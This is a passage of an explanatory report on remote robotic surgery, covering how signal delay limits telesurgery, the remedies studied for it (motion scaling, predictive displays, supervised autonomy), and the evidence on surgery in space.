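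Canadian researchers tested the effects of delay between London, Ontario, and Halifax with ZEUS, the robot used in the first transatlantic operation. Qureshi and colleagues report that the researchers used a wired line with a round trip of 64 milliseconds, a satellite link with a round trip of 580 milliseconds, and a simulated link whose delay they raised in 100-millisecond steps to one second. Surgeons did bench exercises and freed an artery from the inside of a pig's chest wall. The researchers concluded that delay had little effect until the round trip exceeded 400 milliseconds, and that about 600 was the most a surgeon could tolerate.

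The satellite link was only just inside that limit, which may be why people have drawn opposite conclusions from this work. The trade magazine *Satellite Today* reported it, or closely related tests by researchers from the same city, under the headline "Satellite Latency No Problem For Surgeons" (2007). The researchers were more worried about capacity than delay, since every attempt below 3 megabits per second failed, and they advised at least 5. Ueda and colleagues, however, cite a 2007 Canadian comparison of ground and satellite links as evidence that a delay of 600 milliseconds makes operating difficult.

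The largest study on live animals was in China. In *Influence of network latency and bandwidth on robot-assisted laparoscopic telesurgery*, Wang, Ai and colleagues describe 108 operations that surgeons in Beijing performed on pigs in Sanya, 3,000 kilometres away. The network round trip took 49.5 milliseconds, and the full-loop delay was about 170 milliseconds. The team finished every operation remotely, although lost data made the system break down twice.

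Six experienced surgeons did four sets of tasks at full-loop delays of 170, 270 and 320 milliseconds. The tasks ranged from moving the instruments to cutting out part of a kidney. The surgeons completed all of them and rated their workload on scales from 0 to 20. At 270 milliseconds nothing had changed significantly. At 320 milliseconds they reported more time pressure (3.17 against 1.83) and more effort (3.33 against 1.33).

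Wang and colleagues call 320 milliseconds the upper acceptable limit, but it was also the longest delay they tried. They stopped there because the surgeons were working more slowly and with more effort, which the team took as a sign of reduced safety. The study therefore shows that six experts could still operate at 320 milliseconds, but gives little evidence of the delay at which they would have started to injure the animal. The evidence on delay also comes from few operations, because 93 of the 108 took place under normal conditions and only 15 tested delay or capacity.

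Reducing the connection's capacity hindered surgeons less than adding delay did. With only 1 to 5 megabits per second, surgeons still stopped the bleeding from a torn kidney vein and a torn pelvic artery, though the work took more effort. At 0.7 megabits per second, the picture was so blurred that they could not tell tissues apart, and the team abandoned the test.

### The claim that nobody had tested it

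In *Tele-Robotic Surgery for Combat Casualty Care*, an American team (Bartlett, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) reported an even higher tolerance for delay. They connected universities in Chicago and Bethesda, Maryland, 1,096 kilometres apart, and had surgeons at each operate on cadavers at the other. The surgeons did 12 gallbladder removals and 14 dissections of the right side of the large bowel. Mira, the small robot they used, had a delay of 50 milliseconds, the network added 28, and the team deliberately added up to 300 more, for a total of 78 to 378 milliseconds.

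Longer delays did not significantly lengthen the gallbladder operations, and the bowel operations became shorter (p = 0.005). A senior surgeon's ratings of the work stayed between 4 and 5 out of 5. The team attributes the one bile duct injury to the poor condition of the cadaver, not to a mistake.

Delay can't have made the surgeons faster, so they were probably improving with practice as the delays increased, although the abstract doesn't give the order in which the delays were tested. *Tele-Robotic Surgery for Combat Casualty Care*, the journal version of the study by Merchant, Bianco and colleagues, reports that four surgeons did all 26 operations and adapted quickly to each increase. With so few surgeons, a benefit from practice could easily have hidden some harm from delay. The operations were also on cadavers, which don't breathe or bleed, and some of the study's authors work for the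 companies that supplied the robot and the network.

Stephen Bartlett, who led the project, told the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC) that the usual 150-millisecond limit on delay was "just conjecture" and that "nobody had done any real experiments". The Japanese, Canadian and Chinese experiments show that the second claim is wrong. The first is closer to the truth, since none of them found that surgery suddenly becomes unsafe at 150 milliseconds.

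### Why the limits differ

| Experiment | What surgeons worked on | Delay tested | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nankaku and colleagues | Pegs, rope and rings on a moving platform | 0–300 ms, without the robot's own lag | 100 ms |
| dV-Trainer studies | Virtual objects | Up to 1,000 ms | 200–300 ms, with failures beyond 700–800 |
| ZEUS by wire and satellite | Bench tasks and a pig's artery | Up to 1,000 ms, network round trip | About 600 ms |
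| Wang, Ai and colleagues | Live pigs | 170–320 ms, full loop | 320 ms |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Cadavers | 78–378 ms, robot and network | None found |

Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of delay. Nankaku and colleagues counted the network and the video coding but left out the camera and monitor and the robot's mechanical lag, which they put at up to 100 milliseconds. Adding that lag, and about 30 milliseconds for the camera and monitor as in the other Japanese experiment, could raise their limit of 100 milliseconds to a full-loop delay of up to 230, much closer to the 320 from the Chinese experiment on pigs. Asif and colleagues mix the definitions when they call 200 to 320 milliseconds manageable. They define latency as the time until the robot moves, but the 320 they quote is the time until the surgeon sees the result.

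The acceptable delay also depends heavily on the task. In one early test, a surgeon in Baltimore steered a metal pin held by a robot in Singapore, and the researchers considered delays below 700 milliseconds acceptable. Touching a target with a pin requires only one approach, after which the surgeon can stop and look. Chia and colleagues explain the effect of delay with Fitts' law, which relates the time needed to reach a target to the target's distance and size. With a short delay, the hand approaches the target about as fast as usual. With a longer one, the surgeon sees too late that the instrument has reached the target, overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Smaller targets require more of these corrections, and a target that moves by itself makes them harder.

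Mistakes caused by delay also do more harm in tissue than in a peg exercise, where a surgeon who drops a ring loses a few seconds. *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization* (2026) reports that, in suturing tests without the software aid under study, tissue began to tear at a delay of 600 milliseconds, in 2 of 15 stitches, and tore in 7 of 15 at 900 milliseconds.

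In the American study, surgeons with more general surgical experience operated faster and found the work less taxing. But experts may also be quicker to notice problems. For *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system*, eight senior advisers and eight trainees operated on pigs while researchers added delays of up to 200 milliseconds. The advisers tended to give lower ratings at delays of 150 milliseconds or more, while the trainees' ratings hardly changed.

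Most of these limits were also measured with steady delays, often with no data loss. A changing delay is harder to work with, an objection Marescaux raised when asked about 5G, so a connection may be unsafe even if its average delay is below one of these limits.

Together, the experiments suggest that an experienced surgeon can do most tasks at a steady full-loop delay of up to about 200 milliseconds with little loss except time. Between 200 and about 300 milliseconds, the work becomes slower and more tiring, and at some point beyond that, injuries become more likely. Nobody has measured that point in patients, and it would be unethical to raise the delay in a living person until something went wrong.

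### The humanoid's delay budget

The humanoid has a control delay of 156 milliseconds before distance adds any more. Liang and colleagues call the video "low-latency" but give no figure, so the full-loop delay is unknown. The Japanese team's 90 milliseconds for camera, coding and monitor can stand in for the missing video delay, since a remote version of the humanoid would also have to compress its video.

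In the table below, half of each network round trip goes into the control delay and all of it into the full loop.

| Connection | Network round trip | Control delay | Full loop without video | Full loop with 90 ms for video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre, 1,000 km | 20 ms | 166 ms | 176 ms | 266 ms |
| Fibre, 2,800 km | 48 ms | 180 ms | 204 ms | 294 ms |
| Fibre, Singapore–Japan | 77 ms | 195 ms | 233 ms | 323 ms |
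| Starlink, as measured in Japan | 130 ms | 221 ms | 286 ms | 376 ms |
| Space station (minimum) | 480 ms | 396 ms | 636 ms | 726 ms |
| Geostationary satellite, Lhasa–Beijing | 632 ms | 472 ms | 788 ms | 878 ms |
| Moon (minimum) | 2,560 ms | 1,436 ms | 2,716 ms | 2,806 ms |

If the limit is 320 milliseconds, the humanoid and its video take up 246 of them, leaving 74 for the network. That would be enough for about 4,500 kilometres of fibre at the speeds of the Chinese trial. The purpose-built robot in the pig study needed only about 120 milliseconds for everything except the network, which leaves 200, enough for almost 13,000 kilometres. On land, the humanoid's extra delay would therefore reduce its range by about two thirds, though 4,500 kilometres would still connect most rural hospitals to a city in the same country.

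The result is much worse under the Japanese limit, under which the humanoid is too slow for telesurgery at any distance. The limit allows 100 milliseconds for the network and video coding, on top of a robot lag of at most 100. The humanoid's lag is at least 156 milliseconds, which leaves at most 44 of the total 200, and the Japanese team's video coding alone took 50.

Engineers could gain more by speeding up the robot than by improving the network. Cutting its control delay from 156 milliseconds to the Mira robot's 50 would save as much time as removing 7,000 kilometres of cable. The delay in the last column of the table would then fall to about 270 milliseconds for a Starlink connection, but it would still be more than 770 for a link through a geostationary satellite.

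### Operating by satellite

Satellite links matter most for ships, battlefields and settlements without fibre. Bartlett wants to treat wounded sailors in the South China Sea from a hospital in the United States. He said the 300 milliseconds of delay added in the cadaver study simulated a satellite link. That is more than the roughly 100 milliseconds the team expects low-orbit satellites to add, but less than the 480 or more added by geostationary ones.

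Ueda and colleagues tested surgery over a real low-orbit satellite link, with a surgeon in Fukuoka using Starlink to remove part of a lung from a pig in Fukushima. The operation took 2 hours and 44 minutes, with little bleeding and no obvious damage to other organs. Communication cost about $6,220 in total. The Starlink subscription itself was $180 a month, a tiny fraction of the price of the transatlantic line in 2001.

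The surgeon found the average delay of 130 milliseconds acceptable, although it exceeded the 100 milliseconds in the Japan Surgical Society's guidelines. The interruptions are more worrying. About once every five minutes, the picture broke up or the robot lagged for a few seconds, possibly because the connection was switching satellites. That would make about 30 interruptions over the whole operation, which involved separating the arteries and veins of the lung. The surgeon got through them all in one pig, but at the wrong moment a few seconds is long enough for an instrument to do serious harm.

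Surgeons have operated on patients by geostationary satellite. In January 2025, SatNews' *Surgery via satellite* reported five operations on the liver, gallbladder or pancreas through the Chinese satellite Apstar-6D. The patients were in Beijing and the surgeons were in Lhasa, Dali and Sanya. The patients went home the next day. The delay was more than half a second, so the surgeons' experience can't have literally matched Chinese state television's description, quoted in Health Policy Watch's *China pioneers remote surgeries using robots and a satellite*, that they could work "as if they were in the same room as their patients".

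KeAi describes two patients, who were probably among the five. One was a 68-year-old man with liver cancer and the other a 56-year-old man with a benign tumour of the liver's blood vessels. Their operations took 105 and 124 minutes. Both men lost little blood and left hospital within 24 hours with only minor complications. The link lost 2.8% of its data, and its delay of 632 milliseconds was three times the team's stated safety threshold. The surgeons relied on software that predicted and corrected the robot's movements, so the results do not show that a surgeon can operate at that delay without it.

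The distances in the publicity are also misleading. Rong Liu, who led the work, said that satellites extend a robot's service radius from 5,000 to 150,000 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, and 150,000 kilometres is roughly how far a signal travels on a round trip between surgeon and robot via the satellite. Fibre between Lhasa and Beijing would have taken about 45 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the time the satellite link took, although Health Policy Watch wrote that satellites are faster than ground-based systems.

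The team also had a ground-based 5G link as a backup. If the satellite link failed, the robot would hold its position and the system would switch to 5G within 280 milliseconds. This worked because both ends were in cities with good mobile networks. A ship in the middle of an ocean has no 5G, so if its satellite link failed, the robot could only hold still until the connection returned or someone on board took over.

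## What can be done when the delay is too long?

When engineers cannot shorten the delay further, surgeons can adapt their movements to an outdated picture, with or without help from software. They can also leave more of the decisions to a robot or a person at the patient's side.

### Moving and waiting

People who control a robot through a long delay usually make a small movement, wait until the picture shows its result, and then make the next one. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopted this "move and wait" method spontaneously. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, had reported that measurements made without a delay could, under some conditions, predict how long a simple task would take with one.

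The prediction works because every wait costs about the same:

time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

Suppose a task has 100 small moves of one second each, and the operator must check the picture after every one. Without delay, the task takes 100 seconds. With the Moon's delay of about 2.6 seconds, and perhaps 0.2 seconds for the operator to react, each wait adds 2.8 seconds. The task then takes 380 seconds, almost four times as long.

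Precise work slows down even more. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, a master's thesis at MIT, Black (1970) had three students use a mechanical arm to stack blocks, put a peg in a hole and fit a plate over a peg while watching video delayed by 3.5 seconds. The tasks took about ten times as long as without delay, and lining up the parts slowed down the most. By the formula, a delay of 2.6 seconds would have made the tasks take nearly eight times as long.

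With these two factors, the 32 minutes at the console in the humanoid's second operation would become two to four hours. The actual time might be shorter, because a surgeon slowly peeling tissue away does not have to stop after every movement.

Waiting also caused problems. Black's students could not hold the controls still for 3.5 seconds, because even breathing moved their hands, so Black recommended a brake. Modern consoles have a foot pedal for this. The students also could not feel what the arm was touching, so they sometimes pressed it so hard against the table that it could not move sideways, and noticed only after several waits. In a patient, the instrument would have been pressing on the liver or bowel all that time.

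At shorter delays, people tend to keep their hands moving, but more slowly. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* (Korte, Nair and colleagues, 2014), volunteers steering an industrial robot arm along a set path began to alternate between moving and pausing when the delay exceeded 1.5 seconds. Practice also helps. In *Telesurgery of Microscopic Micromanipulator System “NeuRobot” in Neurosurgery*, operators of a small robot for brain surgery took 157 seconds on their first attempt at a task with a 700-millisecond delay, and 99 seconds on their second. Practised operators took about 62 seconds without delay.

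### Shrinking the robot's movements

A surgical console normally makes the robot's movements smaller than the surgeon's. With a scaling factor of 0.2, moving the hand 10 millimetres moves the instrument tip 2 millimetres. Engineers can reduce this factor further when there is a delay, a method they call motion scaling. It works because the distance by which a surgeon overshoots a target depends on how fast the tip is moving:

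overshoot = scaling factor × hand speed × delay

If a surgeon's hand moves at 50 millimetres per second and stops when the instrument tip appears to reach the target, a delay of 750 milliseconds makes the tip overshoot by 7.5 millimetres at a motion-scaling factor of 0.2, and by 3.75 millimetres at 0.1.

Michael Yip of the humanoid team has worked on this method for years. *Motion Scaling Solutions for Improved Performance in High Delay Surgical Teleoperation* (Richter, Orosco and Yip, 2019) compares three fixed scaling factors with two that changed during the task. Seventeen people used a da Vinci robot to move rings between pegs at a delay of 750 milliseconds. One of the changing versions reduced the factor near the pegs, and the other raised it when the hand moved fast, as a computer does with a mouse, so that participants could cross open space quickly and still work precisely at the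 pegs.

| Scaling factor | Delay | Mean error score | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (usual setting) | None | 4.5 | 44 seconds |
| 0.3 | 750 ms | 16.4 | 106 seconds |
| 0.2 (usual setting) | 750 ms | 13.2 | 93 seconds |
| 0.1 | 750 ms | 9.3 | 131 seconds |
| Lower near the pegs | 750 ms | 12.3 | 116 seconds |
| Higher when the hand moves fast | 750 ms | 9.3 | 113 seconds |

The speed-dependent factor gave the best balance between errors and time. Participants made 29% fewer errors than with the usual setting, but took 22% longer. They still made twice as many errors as they did without delay, and took two and a half times as long.

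Reducing the factor near the pegs was less successful, partly because the software did not account for the robot's other instrument. Participants dropped seven rings while passing them from one instrument to the other, compared with two at a fixed factor of 0.1. This version also requires the positions of the obstacles. The team knew where the pegs were, but in a patient the software would have to map soft, moving tissue as the surgeon worked.

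Orosco, Lurie and colleagues (2021), in *Compensatory motion scaling for time-delayed robotic surgery*, found that with a 750-millisecond delay, smaller movements reduced errors and, if anything, saved a little time. This may be consistent with the earlier result, because smaller movements slow the surgeon down but also save time otherwise spent correcting overshoots and picking up dropped rings.

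*From Bench to Bedside* (Richter, Funk and colleagues, 2021) also describes a trial of the method on two anaesthetised pigs. A surgeon removed neck muscles, the thymus and the thyroid gland, mostly with a simulated round-trip delay of 500 milliseconds. Removing the two neck muscles and the thymus on one side took about 30 minutes with the normal factor, 51 with the factor halved, and 27 with a speed-dependent factor. With the normal factor, the bedside assistant saw many uncontrolled movements. The surgeon found operating with the delay very challenging and frustrating, and was also frustrated by how slow the work was with the halved factor.

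Practice may explain some of the speed-dependent factor's success, because the surgeon used it last. But practice cannot explain all the differences between the settings, since the surgeon was much slower with the halved factor than with the normal one, despite using the normal one first. The team tried each setting once, so they could show only that the method is usable in a living animal, and they called for a larger randomised trial.

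The best scaling factor also differs from person to person. In *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* (2025), Lim, Richter and colleagues had ten people without surgical training click on targets with a computer mouse at six scaling factors and four delays. The best factor generally fell as the delay grew, but by different amounts for different people. The team therefore fitted a statistical model to each person's results, starting from the other nine people's results so that a new user would need fewer practice trials. A hospital could test a surgeon this way before an operation and let the software adjust the factor as the delay changed.

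Motion scaling slows the instrument but doesn't compensate for tissue that moves by itself. At 12 breaths a minute, each breath takes five seconds. With the Moon's delay of 2.6 seconds, a command would reach an organ about half a breath after the image the surgeon was responding to, when the organ could be at the opposite end of its movement. A slow instrument also makes it harder to reach a bleeding vessel quickly.

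The humanoid would also benefit less from motion scaling than a da Vinci would. At a scaling factor of 0.1, a hand movement of 5 millimetres should move the tip by 0.5 millimetres. But the humanoid's tip strayed from a straight line by an average of 1.30 millimetres, and lowering the scaling factor does not reduce errors that come from the robot's own arm.

### Showing where the instrument will be

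The computer at the surgeon's end receives each command before the robot does, so it can calculate where the instrument will be and immediately draw it on top of the delayed picture. Engineers call this a predictive display.

Yip's laboratory built a predictive display for the da Vinci. *Augmented Reality Predictive Displays to Help Mitigate the Effects of Delayed Telesurgery* (Richter, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the software tracks the real instruments in the camera picture and uses them to correct the position of the drawn instruments. Small errors remained, and users found even a mismatch of less than a millimetre confusing. The team therefore made the drawn instrument fade out when it came within about 5 millimetres of the real one in the picture, so the display helps with large movements but not fine ones.

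Seven novices and three surgeons tried the display with a delay of one second. With it, their average time for moving rings between pegs fell 19%, from 60.6 seconds to 49.2. Without delay, the average was 29.6 seconds. The number of errors did not change significantly. The team had expected this because most errors happen during fine movements, when the display fades out. Practice may explain part of the improvement in time, because every participant did the delayed task without the display first.

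The display predicts how the instrument will move, but not how the tissue will respond. If the surgeon pulls on the gallbladder, the drawn grasper moves immediately, but the gallbladder appears still until the new picture arrives. If the surgeon nicks an artery, the bleeding doesn't appear on screen for another second. The system also could not follow a moving camera, or hide the drawn instrument when tissue should have covered it.

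Engineers have manipulated rigid objects remotely through much longer delays. *Ground–Space Bilateral Teleoperation of ETS-VII Robot Arm by Direct Bilateral Coupling* (Imaida, Yokokohji and colleagues, 2004) describes a 1999 experiment in which the researchers controlled an arm on a Japanese satellite through a delay of about seven seconds. They used force feedback that they had designed to stay stable at that delay, and their tasks included putting a peg in a hole. A metal peg has a known shape and stays where the arm leaves it, so its behaviour is far easier to predict than a liver's.

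A more ambitious idea is to give the surgeon a virtual copy of the patient. *AI solutions for overcoming delays in telesurgery and telementoring* describes a system in which software at the patient's side recognises the objects in the picture and sends only their positions, which takes much less data than video. The surgeon works on the virtual copy without delay, and the system sends the robot short commands for small parts of the operation. This works as long as the copy matches the patient. If tissue tears or bleeds in a way the software does not recognise, the copy will not show the change, and the surgeon will carry on without knowing about it.

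Lim and colleagues conclude that methods which depend on an accurate model of the surroundings are unsuitable for surgery. That seems too strong for displays that predict only the instrument's position, since the surgeon can still see the real picture. But even these displays would be difficult to use with the humanoid, because a small error in the port's position could put the drawn instrument several millimetres from the real one.

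### Handing short steps to the robot

With supervised autonomy, the camera, the computer and the instrument that carry out a step are all beside the patient, so the robot can respond to the camera images without waiting for a remote signal. The delay affects only the surgeon's instructions.

However, the surgeon cannot rely on stopping the robot in the middle of a mistake. A picture of a wrong cut takes 1.3 seconds to reach Earth from the Moon, and the order to stop takes another 1.3 seconds to return. An instrument moving at 5 millimetres per second would travel 13 millimetres in that time, even if the surgeon reacted instantly. The robot would have to move very slowly or, better, stop by itself after each short step and wait for approval.

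Approval adds little time if the steps are long enough. The Johns Hopkins system divides the clipping and cutting of the gallbladder's duct and artery into 17 tasks. If a surgeon on Earth approved each one for a patient on the Moon, signal delay would add about 44 seconds in total. For a patient on Mars, it would add an hour and 42 minutes when the planet is closest and more than 12 hours when it is farthest away. Supervised autonomy would therefore suit the Moon well, but on Mars the robot would have to work alone for much longer stretches.

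### What autonomous robots have done so far

The Johns Hopkins system, described in *SRT-H* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), uses two AI models. One takes the camera image and outputs the next task in words, and the other turns those words into movements of a da Vinci. According to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*, the models learned from videos of surgeons removing gallbladders from pig cadavers, with captions describing each task. A person can also correct the robot by voice, for example by telling it to "move the left arm a bit to the left". Spoken corrections would suit a long delay, because a short instruction remains useful for longer than a precise hand movement.

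The robot completed all 17 tasks on each of the eight test gallbladders, none of which it had seen before. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that it also worked when the researchers changed its starting position and added blood-like dyes. Donlon writes that the robot took longer than a human surgeon but achieved comparable results.

Eight successes are not many, since a robot that failed on three gallbladders in ten would still succeed on eight in a row about one time in 17. The gallbladders were also no longer in a pig, despite the Cosmos headline. Kim and colleagues call them "ex vivo", meaning outside a living body. Dead organs do not move with breathing, and a dye changes the colour of the tissue without welling up and hiding it, as blood from a cut artery does.

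Accounts differ on how autonomous the robot was. Kim and colleagues write that it worked without human intervention, but *Doctors at Stanford, Johns Hopkins and Optosurgical operate on animal organs* mentions "routine help from humans". Both can be true if people only did jobs such as changing instruments between clipping and cutting, which require different tools.

According to Medical Device Developments' *Autonomous surgical robot reaches new milestone in gallbladder procedures*, the same laboratory's earlier robot, STAR, performed autonomous keyhole surgery on a live pig in 2022, but it followed a predetermined plan and needed specially marked tissue. SRT-H could work on unmarked tissue if the organ was dead. A remote patient would need a robot that can operate on unmarked tissue in a living body.

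SRT-H also did only one stage of the operation. In San Diego, the comparable stage took no more than about a tenth of the console time in either pig. Exposing the duct and artery and freeing the gallbladder from the liver took most of the time. The Johns Hopkins team said a complete autonomous operation was one of its next goals. The Chinese robot of January 2026 came closer to this, but it operated on one pig, which is too few to estimate how often such a robot would fail.

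Much of the research published since then is aimed at making robots easier to train. Surgeons rarely record their instruments' exact movements along with the video, so suitable training examples are scarce. *SurgVIL* (2026) uses openly available surgical videos, which are far more plentiful. *Surgical WAM* (2026) is an attempt to train robots with fewer examples by using a "world-action model", a type of AI that learns to predict how a scene will change as well as how to act in it. If such predictions became accurate enough, they could also show how the tissue will respond, which today's predictive displays do not.

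Other researchers are teaching robots to assist surgeons. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested general-purpose learning methods on suture following, in which an assistant holds the thread while the surgeon sews, and concluded that this kind of help is feasible. A robot assistant could do work that now requires another trained person at the table, though delay would still affect a distant surgeon.

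### Guiding someone at the bedside

In remote guidance, or telementoring, a distant expert advises someone who operates beside the patient. The person operating sees and feels the tissue without delay, so the delay affects only their conversation with the expert.

Even with the Moon's delay, a conversation is possible, though awkward. If the person on site asks whether a structure is the cystic duct, the answer arrives at least 2.6 seconds later, and waiting does no harm if they keep their hands still. Pointing is harder, because the tissue may have shifted by the time an arrow drawn on a moving picture arrives. The expert should therefore draw on a still image and send the two together.

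Advice from Hamilton helped the surgeon in North Bay finish one of the Canadian operations by hand, but that surgeon already knew keyhole surgery. An expert can tell a nurse or a ship's medic where to cut, but cannot teach them the skill of separating an artery from a bile duct by voice. If the artery starts to bleed, the person on site must know how to press on it without waiting for advice.

The delay probably has to be much shorter if the expert giving guidance can also take over the instruments, as in the two-console experiment on pigs. For a patient on Mars, the expert could help plan the operation and look at images during a pause, but could not help with anything urgent.

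### Matching the remedy to the delay

The limits in this table are rough, because most of the tests used rings, pegs or computer targets instead of living tissue.

| Full-loop delay | Typical connection | Most suitable remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.3 seconds | Fibre or low-orbit satellite | Ordinary console control, with smaller movements if necessary | Brief interruptions |
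| About 0.3 to 1 second | Geostationary satellite | Motion scaling, plus a predictive display at the longer delays | Tissue that moves or bleeds |
| About 1 to 3 seconds | Moon | Supervised autonomy or spoken guidance; moving and waiting for simple work that is not urgent | The surgeon cannot stop a mistake in time |
| Several minutes or more | Mars | A trained person on site, or a fully autonomous robot | Robots have done only parts of operations by themselves |

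Surgeons could combine these remedies in one operation. A surgeon working through a geostationary satellite might use motion scaling to expose the cystic duct, let the robot place the clips, and tell someone at the bedside how to control any bleeding. With today's humanoid, the full-loop delay over that connection would be almost 0.9 seconds. The bench tests covered delays that long, but an experienced surgeon found operating on a live pig very challenging at half a second, even with a da Vinci.

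## What has been tried for surgery in space?

Nobody has operated on a person in space, according to *Surgery in space*. Astronauts operated on rats aboard a space shuttle in 1998, and in 2024 surgeons in Nebraska used a small robot on the International Space Station to cut rubber bands. Most of the other evidence comes from an undersea laboratory and from aircraft flights that produce a few seconds of weightlessness at a time.

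### How often would a crew need surgery?

*Surgery for interplanetary space missions* (Khanna, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate of one emergency every 2.4 years for a crew of seven on a Mars mission, or about 0.06 per person per year. At this rate, a crew of four on a two-and-a-half-year trip would have a 45% chance of at least one emergency.

The rate covers all medical emergencies, so the rate for surgery must be lower. It also comes from the general population. Astronauts should be healthier than average because space agencies screen them carefully, but the rate doesn't reflect the effects of spending years in weightlessness and radiation.

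NASA makes its own estimates with the Integrated Medical Model, a computer model of the 100 medical conditions most likely to occur on a mission. Twenty-seven of them might require surgery, mostly sudden abdominal illnesses and injuries. The model gave these results for a crew of four going to Mars:

| | Standard mission | Accelerated mission |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a problem that would justify immediate evacuation from the space station | 29.4% | 6.3% |
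| Chance of a death in the crew | 1.58% | 0.57% |

On the accelerated mission, the surgical problems most likely to require evacuation were kidney stones and dental abscesses, and those most likely to kill were stroke and appendicitis. On the standard mission, bleeding from an injury was also a major cause of death. This fits an older assessment by Kirkpatrick, Ball and colleagues (2009), who wrote in *Severe traumatic injury during long duration spaceflight* that injury was NASA's greatest medical concern beyond Earth orbit, given its likelihood and the harm it would do.

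Khanna and colleagues point out that the model probably underestimates the risk of death, because it does not account for a crew near Mars being unable to evacuate anyone. If only one in ten of the problems that justified evacuation on the standard mission were fatal without a hospital, the risk of death would almost triple, from 1.58% to about 4.5%.

A crew could treat some of these conditions without surgery. Antibiotics usually work for appendicitis and an inflamed gallbladder on Earth, but *Human Health during Space Travel* warns that they may be less reliable in space, where the immune system changes, bacteria can become more harmful, and the crew has few ways to rescue a patient if the drugs fail. Khanna and colleagues report that no agency has had astronauts' appendixes and gallbladders removed before launch as a precaution, and that the evidence does not support doing so. An astronaut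 could therefore still need the operation that the humanoid performed on pigs.

### The way home

In the 1980s, planners wanted to give Space Station Freedom, the project that grew into the International Space Station, a medical facility with an operating table, suction and full anaesthetic equipment. They dropped the idea after deciding to keep a return vehicle at the station. Today's crew has basic surgical instruments, local anaesthetic and an ultrasound machine, and its medical officer is an astronaut with 40 hours of medical training. For any serious case, the plan is to stabilise the patient and return to Earth.

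NASA carried out its first medical evacuation from the space station in January 2026. On 7 January Mike Fincke, the station's commander, suddenly could not speak while eating dinner. Fincke told Dunn (2026), in *He suddenly couldn't speak in space*, that the episode lasted about 20 minutes and that doctors still did not know the cause. The crew examined him with the ultrasound machine, but Dinner (2026), in *NASA reveals the astronaut who required 1st medical evacuation*, reports that he needed more advanced imaging, which the station did not have. The four people who had travelled up together had to leave together, and they splashed down in the Pacific on 15 January, as Warren (2026) reported in *Crew-11 lands after medical situation forces early return*.

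This was not a surgical case. NASA also did not treat it as an emergency, so the eight days between the illness and the landing are not a measure of how fast a crew could return. Evacuation is disruptive even close to Earth. In this case, NASA cancelled a spacewalk, and three people had to run the station for about a month.

A crew on the Moon would need about three days to get home. A crew on its way to Mars could not turn round, because its ship would not carry enough fuel, and the return journey from Mars takes at least several months. Someone with a burst appendix would therefore need treatment on board.

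### Operations on animals

Surgeons first tested surgery in weightlessness on aircraft that fly a series of steep arcs. Everything in the cabin is weightless for 20 to 25 seconds on each arc and heavier than normal between arcs.

The earliest of these experiments were abdominal operations on rabbits. Later teams repaired rabbits' neck arteries and aortas, and practised emergency procedures such as chest drains and artificial ventilation on pigs. A surgeon on the ground guided the insertion of the chest drains by live link. Most of the procedures were no harder than on Earth.

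Khanna and colleagues conclude that weightlessness does not seem to impair surgical skill, provided the surgeon, patient and instruments are secured. The evidence is quite good for open surgery. Stitching took longer in weightlessness, but the stitches were almost as well placed. In another experiment, ten surgeons opened the abdomen of an artificial torso, looked for a hidden source of bleeding and packed it. They found the whole operation harder in weightlessness, but rated most stages the same. They also opened the abdomen faster when weightless.

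The results for keyhole surgery are worse. When 20 surgeons did four basic exercises on a keyhole trainer, they completed fewer in weightlessness than on the ground. *Individual predictors of sensorimotor adaptability* describes another flight experiment in which people tying knots with keyhole instruments gripped the handles harder and tied worse knots. Some of this may be due to the aircraft, because surgeons on board have to stop every 25 seconds while their weight nearly doubles, which would not happen in orbit.

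Neurolab, a 16-day shuttle mission in 1998, avoided this problem. Its crew anaesthetised rats inside a sealed workstation, opened their skulls, chests, abdomens and spines, and closed the wounds. (Khanna and colleagues call the animals mice, but *Individual predictors of sensorimotor adaptability* and *Surgery in the Next Space Missions* describe rats.) The crew noticed no loss of dexterity, but the operations took longer than on Earth because the crew had to keep every instrument and supply from floating away.

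The operators were a physician and a veterinarian who had trained for the work for almost two years, so their success is weak evidence that a medical officer with 40 hours of training could succeed. They also operated on animals that weigh a few hundred grams and contain only a few teaspoons of blood.

### Robots under the sea

NASA tested remote surgery for space in Aquarius, a laboratory about 18 metres below the sea surface, where astronauts and doctors lived during missions called NEEMO. Like a spacecraft, Aquarius is cramped and hard to leave, but its crew is not weightless. NASA could therefore use the missions to study how distance and delay affect surgery, but not how weightlessness does.

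On NEEMO 7, surgeons in Canada talked the crew through five procedures on models, including draining an abscess, repairing a blood vessel and removing a gallbladder. The crew used AESOP, a robot arm from the maker of ZEUS. Mehran Anvari, who had set up the remote surgery service for North Bay, co-wrote the report on the mission. The report recommended a reliable connection, mentors who know the robot, and a vocabulary agreed between the expert and the person at the patient's side.

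On NEEMO 9 the crew assembled the M7, a surgical robot from SRI International, and surgeons on land used it to stitch. The team tested delays of 750 milliseconds and about 3 seconds, the latter slightly longer than the round-trip delay to the Moon. The stitching succeeded at the longer delay, but a single knot took 10 minutes. At that rate, tying the knots in an operation that needs 20 would take more than three hours.

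In the next robotic mission, NEEMO 12, a surgeon working with a delay of 500 to 1,000 milliseconds moved an ultrasound probe until a model blood vessel appeared on the screen, then marked the target. The M7 robot inserted the needle by itself. This was an early case of supervised autonomy, but the vessel stayed still and the needle only had to travel along an axis that the team had lined up beforehand.

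The M7 also flew on an aircraft, with software that measured acceleration and damped the surgeon's controls to match. The software made sewing much easier while the pull of gravity was changing, but did not help during steady weightlessness. It would be more useful in a helicopter or an ambulance than in orbit.

### Rubber bands in orbit

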